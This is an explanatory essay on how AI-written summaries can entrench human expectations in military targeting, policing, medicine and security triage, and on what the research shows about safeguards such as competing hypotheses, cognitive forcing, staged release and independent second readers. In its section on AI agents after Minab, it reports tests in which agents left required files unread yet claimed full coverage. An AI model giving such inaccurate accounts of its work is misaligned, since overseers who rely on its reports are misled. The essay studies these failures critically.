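The most detailed account is The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The United States struck a building that it had classified as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't connected to the official database from which the military develops targets, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. According to the New York Times, the satellite images used for the strike were seven years old.

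The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never had a link to it. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

### Old records or too much reliance on AI?

Early suspicion fell on AI, but some of the first leaks blamed people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They blamed those who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists long before a war. Newer images of the compound showed extra walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have turned up the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely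 to make this mistake because it can compare images and search public records faster than people can. That may be true, but it is a guess, because nobody is known to have run such a check.

Six months later the emphasis had shifted. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review listed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing to the strike. Erfan's headline presents one of these four factors as the cause and attributes this to the Pentagon, which has published no such conclusion. Bloomberg's sources were probably better informed than Albergotti's, who spoke when the investigation had barely begun, but they too are anonymous.

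The two accounts are compatible. A person failed to correct a record, the targeting system used the record, and too few people had time to question it. According to earlier reports, the military's AI suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If a proper check takes an analyst one hour, checking them all would take 125 analysts an eight-hour shift. An organisation that has cut its staff may rely on software because it has no other way to keep up. Investigators could then describe the same failure as understaffing or as overreliance on software.

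The phrase "overreliance on AI" also leaves unclear which AI is meant. Language models are only one part of the Maven Smart System, which also draws on satellite images and radar. Albergotti describes Anthropic's Claude as scanning and summarising relevant documents within Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested the 1,000 or so targets, but Defense One reports that Claude did not recommend targets directly. Neither outlet describes a summary of the Minab site or anyone who read one. No public evidence shows that an AI-written summary caused the strike.

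If a model had written a summary from the target database, it would have written something like "naval facility of the Revolutionary Guard", which would have matched the database. A reviewer comparing the two would have found nothing wrong, even though the database was out of date, because the anomaly was in a different system.

The case is slight evidence for the third link, in which an expectation changes what someone notices. People reviewed the site repeatedly while it was still labeled as military. An analyst who believes that a compound is a naval base may take a new wall for a security measure. But Albergotti points out that reviewers who did not compare old and new photographs had little reason to doubt the label. If they made no comparison, they did not misread the change, because they never saw it. Investigators could test whether the label affects what analysts notice by showing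 them the old and new images, labeling the site "naval facility" for only some analysts, and counting how many in each group suspect a school.

It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional step that checks the intelligence behind a target. Central Command did review its targets before the operations. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan is the retired general who founded Project Maven, the programme behind the system. He said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

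### More AI after Minab

Some targeting specialists want more automation. Software could check each target against a public service such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for a person to examine, which might have identified the school. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents, but describes it only in outline, so it is unclear what will change in Maven or whether an agent could have found the analyst's 2019 note.

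An agent that searched every database would address the failure at Minab more directly than a better summary would, but someone would still have to confirm that it had searched them all. In the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents often left required files unread and then claimed full coverage. A commander who reads "checked against all available records" might have less reason to order a manual check than one who knows that nobody has looked.

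Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced harm to civilians or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths does not by itself show that Maven made strikes more dangerous to civilians, since a military that strikes more targets can kill more civilians even if each strike is no less accurate.

### Which errors come to light

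The cases of the ship and the football match became public partly because each involved a statement that someone could show to be false. Anyone with a list of West Ham's fixtures could see that the match never happened. A misleading omission is much less likely to make the news. If Copilot had instead described the disorder in Amsterdam accurately but left out the quieter matches in Greece, Ukraine and Denmark, a fact-check would have found no false statements and the chief constable would not have had to apologise. The account would also have supported the force's expectation far better than the invented match did.

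## Does presenting competing explanations help?

Many proposed remedies for expectancy bias ask the operator to test competing hypotheses, which are two or more explanations of the same evidence, instead of considering a single account. For example, if someone at West Midlands Police had been told to argue that Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans were no more dangerous than other visitors, that person would have had to look up the club's quieter matches. Intelligence agencies have taught a formal version of this method for years. Researchers have tested it, but mostly with people who worked through the explanations themselves rather than reading them in an AI's briefing.

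### Heuer's eight steps

The best-known method of presenting competing explanations is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. He complained that analysts usually pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop there, without noticing that most of the support they find also fits other answers.

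The book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with people who have different backgrounds.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include assumptions, and anything you would expect to see but do not.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and judge how well it fits each explanation.
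4. Reword the explanations if necessary, and delete evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Compare the explanations by trying to disprove them.
6. Work out which few items the conclusion depends on, and check those again.
7. Report how likely each explanation is, not just the likeliest.
8. Name future observations that would show the conclusion was wrong.

Step 3 is meant to identify *diagnostic* evidence, which changes how likely the explanations are relative to each other. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because many illnesses cause fever.

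In step 5, the analyst counts the evidence against each explanation rather than the evidence for it. Heuer argues that no amount of evidence that fits an explanation can prove it, because the same evidence may also fit a rival. But a single item that clearly contradicts an explanation may be enough to reject it.

### An alert at 3 a.m.

In an invented case, a security analyst receives an alert at 3 a.m. that a large amount of data is leaving a server. An intruder may be stealing the data, a backup job may be copying it to another site, or the sensor may be faulty. The analyst scores each item of evidence 0 if it fits an explanation, −1 if it counts against it, and −2 if it counts strongly against it:

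| Evidence | Intruder | Backup job | Faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor reported a large transfer at 3 a.m. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antivirus software found nothing on the server | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The router, a separate device, logged the same transfer | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| The receiving address is not on the list of backup sites | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The sensor passed a test an hour later | 0 | 0 | −1 |
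| **Total** | **0** | **−1** | **−3** |

The first two items fit all three explanations, so the analyst deletes them. A faulty sensor can report a transfer at any hour, and antivirus software can miss an intruder who uses ordinary administration tools. The totals stay the same, and an intruder is the leading explanation.

An analyst who expected a backup and looked only for supporting evidence would have found four items, all of which also fit an intruder. Only the address distinguishes the two explanations, so the analyst should check it first. If the list of backup sites is out of date, the −1 no longer applies and the two explanations score the same.

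Suppose there is an intruder, but the AI that drew up the table left that explanation out. A backup job then has the best score, and the analyst may decide that the company has a new backup site and close the alert. More careful scoring would not help, because every score in the remaining columns is correct. The only clue is that some evidence counts against both remaining explanations, and a single −1 is easy to explain away. Heuer recognised this weakness and cited research showing that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities.

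### Using the table to find what is missing

The same steps can expose a gap in a summary. The invented summary of the hip patient mentioned eating, walking with a frame, controlled pain and a clean wound. A nurse could compare "normal recovery" with "blood clot in the leg". A patient with an early clot may also eat, walk and have a clean wound, so these items do little to show which explanation is right, and step 4 leaves the table almost empty. The summary therefore gives the nurse little reason to rule out a clot. In step 2, the nurse also has to ask what a clot would look like. It could make the calf sore or swollen, so the nurse has a reason to open the log or examine the leg. But this works only if somebody has listed a clot as a possible explanation.

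Heuer makes a similar point about India's 1998 nuclear tests. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. In Heuer's view, analysts should have considered that India might be hiding its preparations, and asked whether they could expect to see any signs if it was. A lack of evidence for an explanation does not disprove it.

This advice could encourage the kind of reasoning seen in Uruzgan, where the drone crew seem to have assumed that the men had weapons but were hiding them. Asking the same question of every explanation guards against this. If the men were civilians, the crew would also have expected to see no weapons. Seeing none was at least as likely with civilians as with insurgents, so it could not be evidence that the men were insurgents.

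### What the scores ignore

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) counts only the evidence against an explanation, so it can favour one with almost no evidence for it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, give an example that scores each piece of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with the explanation) to 2 (highly consistent). One explanation scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH prefers the second because its negative scores add up to −1 rather than −2.

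Mandel and colleagues suggest that this rule may come from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about science. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but a single report rarely refutes a claim about a particular event. Heuer, however, called the count a rough ranking and wrote that the analyst, not the table, must make the decision. He also suggested that analysts could enter the probability of seeing each item of evidence if the explanation were true.

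Those probabilities supply the likelihood ratios for Bayes' rule, but the rule also needs prior odds, and ACH has no step for estimating them. The router's log has all but ruled out a faulty sensor, which leaves a backup or an intruder. Suppose that 95 of the last 96 unexplained night-time transfers at the company were backups and one was an intruder. If an unlisted address is 20 times as likely with an intruder as with a backup, the odds of an intruder rise from 1:95 to 20:95, a probability of about 17%. The table ranks the intruder first, although a backup is still far more probable. A 17% chance of theft justifies calling the backup team, but perhaps not shutting down the company's servers.

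### Tests with intelligence analysts

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons, a 2004 law required American intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind. A 2009 US government manual calls ACH highly effective when there is a lot of data to evaluate but, as Mandel and colleagues point out, cites no evidence for this.

An experiment tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half, chosen at random, were trained in ACH and told to use it. The others could work as they liked and were trained only afterwards. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) then examined the same analysts' written work in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*.

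The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe. For example, 90% of the people in each of two tribes were under 40, compared with 10% in each of the other two. If the traits are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 46%, 31%, 15% and 8% for the four tribes.

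| | Used ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the tribes' population shares into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between the judged and calculated usefulness of the traits | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random answers would have produced an average error of 33 points. The differences in the first three rows could be due to chance, but those in the last two probably are not. ACH helped analysts recognise which traits were useful, as step 3 intends, but this did not lead to better answers. Analysts who judged usefulness better were also more accurate in the group without ACH, but there was almost no such relationship in the ACH group.

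A defender of ACH could reply that the analysts did not use it properly. Only five of the 25 followed their training and based their conclusion solely on the evidence against each tribe, and nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. Departing from the scoring rule may have been sensible, since it is hard to justify ignoring supporting evidence. But if analysts do not follow the method during a quiet training session, operators are unlikely to follow it during an emergency.

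The experiment has a more serious limitation as evidence about summaries. Nobody had given the analysts a misleading account first, so they had no fixed expectation for ACH to correct. Even without ACH, all 25 analysts in that group considered all four tribes, and 14 of them drew a table like Heuer's without being asked.

Other experiments come closer. In 2008, Lehner and others gave 24 people evidence in stages, with later evidence supporting an explanation that earlier evidence had contradicted. According to Dhami and colleagues, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias in the participants without analytic experience but not in the experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with. With so few participants, either result could be due to chance.

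In 2019, Martha Whitesmith reported that Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received evidence (cited in Karvetski and Mandel, 2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*). This is the most discouraging result for anyone hoping that ACH will undo the effect of reading a summary first. A related meta-analysis, *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, found no compelling evidence that such biases affect intelligence analysis differently from other work.

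In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), participants with and without ACH preferred questions that might clear the suspect. Here too there was little bias for the method to correct, and those with ACH did not apply it properly.

Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH with vaguer evidence of the kind analysts usually receive. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti was by a gang member or a street artist. The evidence included words such as "likely" and reports from informants of varying reliability. The cases had no known right answer, so the researchers measured whether each person's judgements were consistent with one another, and found that ACH gave no advantage.

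They also describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated items as independent evidence, and did so more when the overlap was more obvious. An AI-written table could easily cause the same double counting by listing a sensor report in one row and a summary of that report in another.

Simple arithmetic worked better than Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%. For example, if an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the researchers subtracted five points from each. This reduced the average error by 35%, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%. Averaging random answers also reduced their error, so part of the gain came from smoothing out extreme numbers.

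### Consider the opposite

A much shorter method is to ask the reader to imagine that the evidence had pointed the other way. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston, who found that this instruction made people less likely to discount conflicting evidence.

In the 3 a.m. case, an analyst who expects a backup sees that the address is not on the list and suspects that the list is out of date. The analyst should ask, "If the address had been on the list, would I have doubted the list?" If not, the doubt probably comes from the expectation rather than from evidence about the list.

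Unlike ACH, this method does not require a complete set of explanations, and asking the question takes only a few seconds. It is meant for people who notice a conflicting fact and explain it away. It cannot help a nurse whose summary omitted the sore calf, because the nurse has no such fact to reconsider.

Dhami and colleagues mention two other methods. One is to show people conflicting evidence before they start searching, which makes them search less for supporting evidence. The other is to spell out the alternative in the question, for example "How likely is it that this is a backup rather than something else?" Williams and Mandel found in 2007 that such wording made probability judgements more accurate and coherent. Dhami and colleagues consider such methods better tested than analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), but their own experiment did not compare them with ACH.

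### A display designed after the Vincennes

Naval officers may have only minutes to compare explanations. After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display the programme developed for a ship's captain and tactical action officer.

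In earlier tests with existing equipment, experienced officers confused track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned later. When they were working out what was happening, 87% of their exchanges of information involved matching events to ones they had experienced before, and only 12% involved constructing a new explanation. A method like analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) therefore requires officers to do something they rarely do in practice.

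One panel of the new display, Basis for Assessment, listed the evidence for and against the current view of an aircraft as a threat, a non-threat or unknown. It also listed missing information and the assumptions behind that view. For instance, treating an aircraft as a threat might require assuming that it was armed, which the captain could check by sending a friendly aircraft.

Eight expert teams each completed four simulated peacekeeping scenarios, two with a prototype and two without. With the prototype, teams needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

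The list of evidence may have had little to do with these results. Morrison and colleagues could not test the panels separately, and the display they describe also shows an aircraft's past movements and an arrow showing whether it is climbing or descending. Such an arrow might have corrected the altitude error on the Vincennes without any list of explanations. The teams also used an earlier version of the display, and Liebhaber and Feher (*Air Threat Assessment*) describe the list as part of later versions. None of the three results shows how often teams fired on harmless aircraft.

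Liebhaber and Feher write that the Navy had done little research on the list itself and that experienced personnel thought it needed several improvements. In follow-up studies, air-defence personnel formed a view of what type of aircraft they were tracking and fitted conflicting data into it. They offered an explanation for the conflict in about 36% of cases with unexpected data. The studies found no evidence that anyone changed their mind about the type of aircraft, although personnel did change their threat rating when an important item conflicted. Listing contrary evidence may therefore change how worried an officer is about a supposed F-14 without making them wonder whether it is an airliner.

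The researchers also developed an algorithm that rated threats much as 17 experienced personnel did, with a correlation of 0.71. They wanted such a system to match human priorities closely and to protect users from bias. These aims conflict wherever the humans are biased, because an algorithm that reproduces their mistakes cannot help correct them.

### Asking an AI for the other side

Heuer noted that discussing alternatives makes reports longer, and that many analysts think it makes them less persuasive. A language model can draft the alternatives in seconds, which saves the writer much of the work, but the reader still has to work through them.

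A two-sided briefing is the closest equivalent to ACH. For the 3 a.m. alert, the model would list an intruder, a backup and a faulty sensor, with the evidence for and against each. In the simpler devil's advocate approach, one model writes the usual summary, then the same model or another argues against its conclusion. If the summary called the transfer a backup, the devil's advocate would point out that the address is not on the list.

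A model playing devil's advocate has to object even when the summary is right. If 95 of 96 transfers are backups, an analyst will read 95 objections to summaries that were correct for every useful one, and may soon stop reading them. The objections would be more useful if the model could also report that it had found no serious evidence against the conclusion, but the analyst might take that report as another reason to stop looking.

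In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an approach called "evaluative AI". The system gives evidence for and against the explanations a person is considering but doesn't recommend one, so the operator has no verdict to defer to. But an analyst who considers only a backup and a faulty sensor could receive excellent evidence about both and still miss an intruder. A system that also suggested explanations would reduce this risk, but it would bring some of the model's own biases into the list.

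The ACH experiments cannot show whether these designs work, because the participants evaluated the evidence themselves. An AI-written table might help more, because the model could score the evidence consistently, or it might help less, because the operator would not have to think about each score.

Some experiments on AI output suggest how such a table could go wrong. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had trouble rejecting wrong answers when a cited passage seemed to support them, so a briefing that cites a relevant-sounding passage for every explanation could make the wrong ones more convincing. The model's expectations could also affect the scores, as they affected the answers in Zeevi and colleagues' laboratory puzzles. A model that tends to classify night-time transfers as backups might score the unlisted address as 0 instead of −1, and the analyst would have no reason to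 check it.

An empty "evidence against" section is also ambiguous, because the model may have searched and found nothing, or it may never have opened the relevant file. A briefing should therefore list the sources the model searched for each explanation, taken from the system's log rather than the model's own account.

### The costs of a longer list

Suppose an analyst takes 20 seconds to read a summary with one explanation and a minute to read one with three. At nearly 3,000 alerts a day, the average in the survey Antipov cites, the longer summaries would add about 33 hours of reading a day. Using them for only one alert in a hundred would add about 20 minutes. Heuer did not intend analysts to use his full procedure for every issue, and thought those with practice would need it only for highly controversial ones. A security team could reserve the longer summaries for cases in which a mistake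 would be serious and the leading explanation depends on one or two items. However, if the team selects those cases by the model's confidence, analysts will still get the short version when the model is confident but wrong.

A longer list can also create false balance, because operators may read three columns of equal width as three equally likely explanations, even when one of them accounts for 95 cases in 96. The analysts in the tribe experiment gave their four explanations a combined probability far above 100%, so considering each in turn seems to make people overrate them all. Showing how often each explanation has been right would help, and air-defence officers interviewed for the TADMUS programme recommended something similar. But intruders are rare, and an operator who sees "1 in 96" on every alert may take it as a reason to ignore the other evidence.

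The opposite problem is an alternative that nobody could take seriously. If the table had compared a backup with two far-fetched explanations, the analyst would have chosen the backup with more confidence than before, because it looked better than both. A model told to give three explanations will produce three, whether or not the evidence suggests that many. It would be better to ask for any explanation that would change what the operator should do, along with an observation that could confirm it or rule it out. An intruder is such an explanation, because the analyst would disconnect the server instead of going back to sleep, and a call to the backup team could show whether it was right.

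Explanations that come from one model may also all miss the same evidence. If the model's search misses the note about the sore calf, none of the explanations will account for it, and running the same model three times on the same incomplete records will not recover it. A second model might suggest other explanations, but it would need to search the original records rather than the first model's summary. Heuer's first step uses people with different backgrounds because they think of different possibilities. In the 3 a.m. case, someone on the backup team might know that the company has no new site, which no model could work out from a list that may be out of date.

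## Which other safeguards work, and how can they be tested?

A briefing that lists competing explanations helps only if the right one is among them. Most other safeguards don't need such a list. They change when operators read the summary, what they see beside it or who else examines the evidence. Few researchers have tested these safeguards on AI-written summaries, so much of the evidence about them comes from experiments with AI advice.

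### Writing down a judgement first

An operator who records a judgement before opening the summary can compare the two. The night nurse could look at the patient, write "left calf looks swollen, cause unclear", and only then read "recovering well". The two accounts conflict, so the nurse has a reason to open the log.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, an approach called cognitive forcing. In one, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer; in another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion; in the third, they clicked a button if they wanted to see it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

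| Found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing restored a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so answering first may have no special advantage over a short delay. Forcing also seems to have reduced accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%, judging by the figures in the table. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that forcing makes people rely less on both correct and wrong suggestions.

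Professionals react similarly. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists who made a provisional assessment before seeing an AI's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. According to research cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement. A nurse who has written "normal recovery" might therefore dismiss a summary that correctly warns of a clot, and so hold on to an early guess as Bruner and Potter's viewers did with blurred pictures.

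Later tests of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance without making the work more demanding. Adding a question about what would happen if a step changed did not help further, although participants thought it was the more helpful question.

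In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people used a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. A warning at the right moment reduced how often they followed the chatbot from 71.7% to 53.7%. Requiring a written reply to the warning, a forcing strategy, added no detectable benefit, but with only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small one. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and others in which forcing strategies failed to reduce the effect of biased AI advice about mental health emergencies. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on safeguards against anchoring, cites a 2014 controlled trial that found forcing strategies ineffective in diagnosis.

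The form for a first judgement should allow "I don't know yet". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less ready to give that answer once they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong. The operator also needs raw data to judge, but nobody can read a record of 580 sentences before every summary, so a ward would have to choose a small sample, such as the latest readings and a look at the patient. If the anomaly is outside that sample, judging first won't reveal it.

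### Releasing information in stages

Forensic laboratories have a stricter version of the same idea. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official review found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. An examiner who studies a suspect's print first can start to see its features in a smudged print from the scene.

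Itiel Dror and colleagues developed linear sequential unmasking to keep forensic examiners from seeing what they expect. Examiners study the evidence before they receive the suspect's print or any theory of the crime. *Biased and Biasing* extends the principle to detectives, who should watch camera footage before they read eyewitness testimony. An expanded version of the method puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first, according to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers laboratories a worksheet for applying it.

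By these criteria, an AI-written summary should come late, because it interprets other evidence and can bias the reader. In the 3 a.m. alert example, the analyst would see the router's log, then the list of backup sites, and then the summary, and would write down an opinion at each stage.

There is good evidence for the problem that staged release addresses. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review in which 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines showed an influence of confirmation bias. It is harder to say how much accuracy staged release restores, because evidence that context misleads examiners doesn't show that changing the order corrects them. Someone also has to do the work of deciding the order for each type of case. A ward would need an exception for urgent facts, such as a severe allergy, which should never wait for stage three.

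### A fixed place for facts that do not fit

Every summary could include the heading "Does not fit the picture above", under which the model must list anything that conflicts with its main account. The sore calf would then compete for space only with other conflicting details.

The nearest thing to a test is *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that highlights passages a medical summary has probably left out. A model scores each sentence of the source for importance and for how likely it is to be missing from the summary, and the tool highlights sentences that pass a threshold on both scores. The researchers set the thresholds using sample documents with known omissions, so that on average the tool should miss no more than 15% of the important omissions.

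In 75 reviews by clinicians, the share of omissions found rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with a tool that highlighted them, and the reviews took no longer. But the clinicians' own detection rate rose only to 60.3%, so the 79.0% apparently includes omissions that the tool highlighted and the clinicians still missed.

The tool works best on short documents. It highlighted about two sentences per radiology report, but for hospital discharge records it highlighted 236 of 359 sentences on average, so the clinician would still have to read most of the record. Because the 15% limit is an average, the tool could still miss every omission in one patient's record.

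The wording under the heading may matter too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or police to a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When it only attached a descriptive flag, their decisions were as unbiased as without AI. This is evidence against descriptions being harder to resist than recommendations, although these participants could judge the cases well without AI. "14:00, left calf sore, maybe swollen" is probably a better entry than "Rule out clot", because the nurse can check it against the patient's leg.

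An empty heading is ambiguous in the same way as an empty "evidence against" section. If the model always fills the heading with trivia, readers will learn to skip it.

### Links from each claim to its source

Links to the source let the reader check a statement without searching the whole record, and large models now supply them reliably. According to *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), every quotation that Claude Opus 5 attached to its clinical claims matched the source word for word, compared with 69% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Three small models gave no exact quotation for more than 40% of their claims, so a hospital that picks a cheap model may get links that don't lead to the supporting text.

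Readers seldom open the sources linked in AI answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. On pages with an AI summary, they clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. These were mostly casual searches, but students in another study also checked few references when their task was to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with the system whose references they used most, the students hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%.

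Opening a link to a cited source does not always help either. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), researchers gave some participants random, irrelevant citations, and those who opened one did not trust the chatbot less afterwards.

Better design can make summaries easier to check. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes summaries in which clicking a sentence opens the original note at the matching line. The 46 clinicians and medical students who tested the interface rated its usability at 86 out of 100, but the researchers did not measure whether it helped participants catch more errors. The software marks a sentence as verified when its wording is similar enough to a line in the note, so it could mark "calf sore" as verified when the note reads "calf not sore".

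No statement in the summary "recovering well, eating, walking" links to the calf entry. A nurse who clicked through to the 15:30 entry about the walk might, by chance, see the 14:00 calf entry just above it.

### Uncertainty and the age of the data

In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) expects that with AI, commanders and their staffs will have less information to assemble and more uncertainty to judge. A summary could help them judge that uncertainty by including the model's confidence level and the age of its evidence.

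The evidence on confidence figures conflicts. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on house prices in which showing a model's confidence helped people trust it to the right degree. In Buçinca's experiment, one group saw a message such as "The AI is 60% confident" whenever the AI was unsure, and did no better than people who saw only its explanation. Confidence figures can also do harm. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches, each with a similarity score supposedly from the software. The scores were random, yet people thought the faces with high scores looked more like the criminal. Before an organisation displays such figures, it should check that statements marked 90% are right about nine times in ten.

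The age of the data is easier to get right, because software can copy the time from the record without using the model. A nurse who reads "Stable (last checked 14:05)" at 16:00 can see that the statement is nearly two hours old. The label has to show when the observation was made. Staff had reviewed the entry for the building in Minab several times, so a "last reviewed" date could have made seven-year-old images look recent.

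### A second reader who has not seen the summary

Suppose two operators each miss one anomaly in five. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same anomaly in only 4% of cases. But if both have read the same misleading summary, they may miss the same anomalies, and the share missed by both could be close to 20%. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, makes the same point about combining an AI with human readers. A further review can correct the AI's errors only where the human readers do not share them.

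The second reader should not know the first reader's conclusion. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes fingerprint examiners who had concluded that two prints matched, but often abandoned that conclusion after learning of an earlier erroneous match.

A second, independent reading is the most direct protection against a shared expectation, but it also takes the most staff time, because it repeats the reading that the summary was supposed to save. It also adds false alarms. If two readers each raise a false alarm in 10% of normal cases, independently of each other, at least one of them will raise one in 19% of normal cases. A hospital could keep second readings for cases where a miss would be serious, plus a random sample of the rest to find out what the first readers are missing.

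### Training

Telling people about bias does little by itself. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) argues that self-awareness is not enough and that experts need procedures imposed from outside. In *AI Watchdog*, people briefed beforehand were best at spotting manipulative messages, but they did not follow the chatbot significantly less often.

Skill at the task helps more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right next step for 84.0% of breast images when the AI's risk estimate was right and 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell among trainees early in their residency but held steady among advanced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern when an AI marked harmless blood vessels as suspicious.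 The share of these scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. These studies are small, and even very experienced radiologists were affected in Dratsch's mammogram experiment. Practice on realistic cases, with feedback on what one missed, therefore looks more promising than a lecture on bias, though expertise takes months or years to build.

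### What fits into minutes

Most of these safeguards have a short form and a long one:

| Safeguard | Decision in minutes | Decision in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | One line after a look at the current readings | A written assessment of the main reports |
| Staged release | Current readings appear before the summary | An opinion recorded at every stage |
| Facts that do not fit | One or two, at the top | All highlighted passages |
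| Source links | Open the one on which the action depends | Check every important claim |
| Uncertainty and data age | Shown beside each claim | The same, with old items updated |
| Second reader | A colleague looks at the raw screen before hearing the first opinion | A full independent reading |

Captain Rogers of the Vincennes had under four minutes to decide whether to fire, so even some of the short versions of these safeguards would have been difficult for him to use. Labels and a field for conflicting facts suit emergencies best, because someone prepares them before the operator needs them. Training also has to happen beforehand.

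### Measuring the effect on one's own staff

An organisation can't settle the matter by asking its staff. Shoppers misjudged what had swayed them, and Ghosh's participants preferred the less effective question. It needs an experiment, which could run as follows:

1. Collect old cases and remove the names. Experienced staff add an anomaly to half of them, such as a note about a sore calf.
2. Prepare three summaries of each case with an anomaly. One mentions it, one plays it down ("some leg discomfort, as expected") and one omits it.
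3. Assign readers at random to get the raw data alone, the summary followed by the raw data, or the raw data followed by the summary. Nobody sees the same case twice.
4. Record each reader's decision, the time taken and which parts of the record they opened. Then ask what they noticed.

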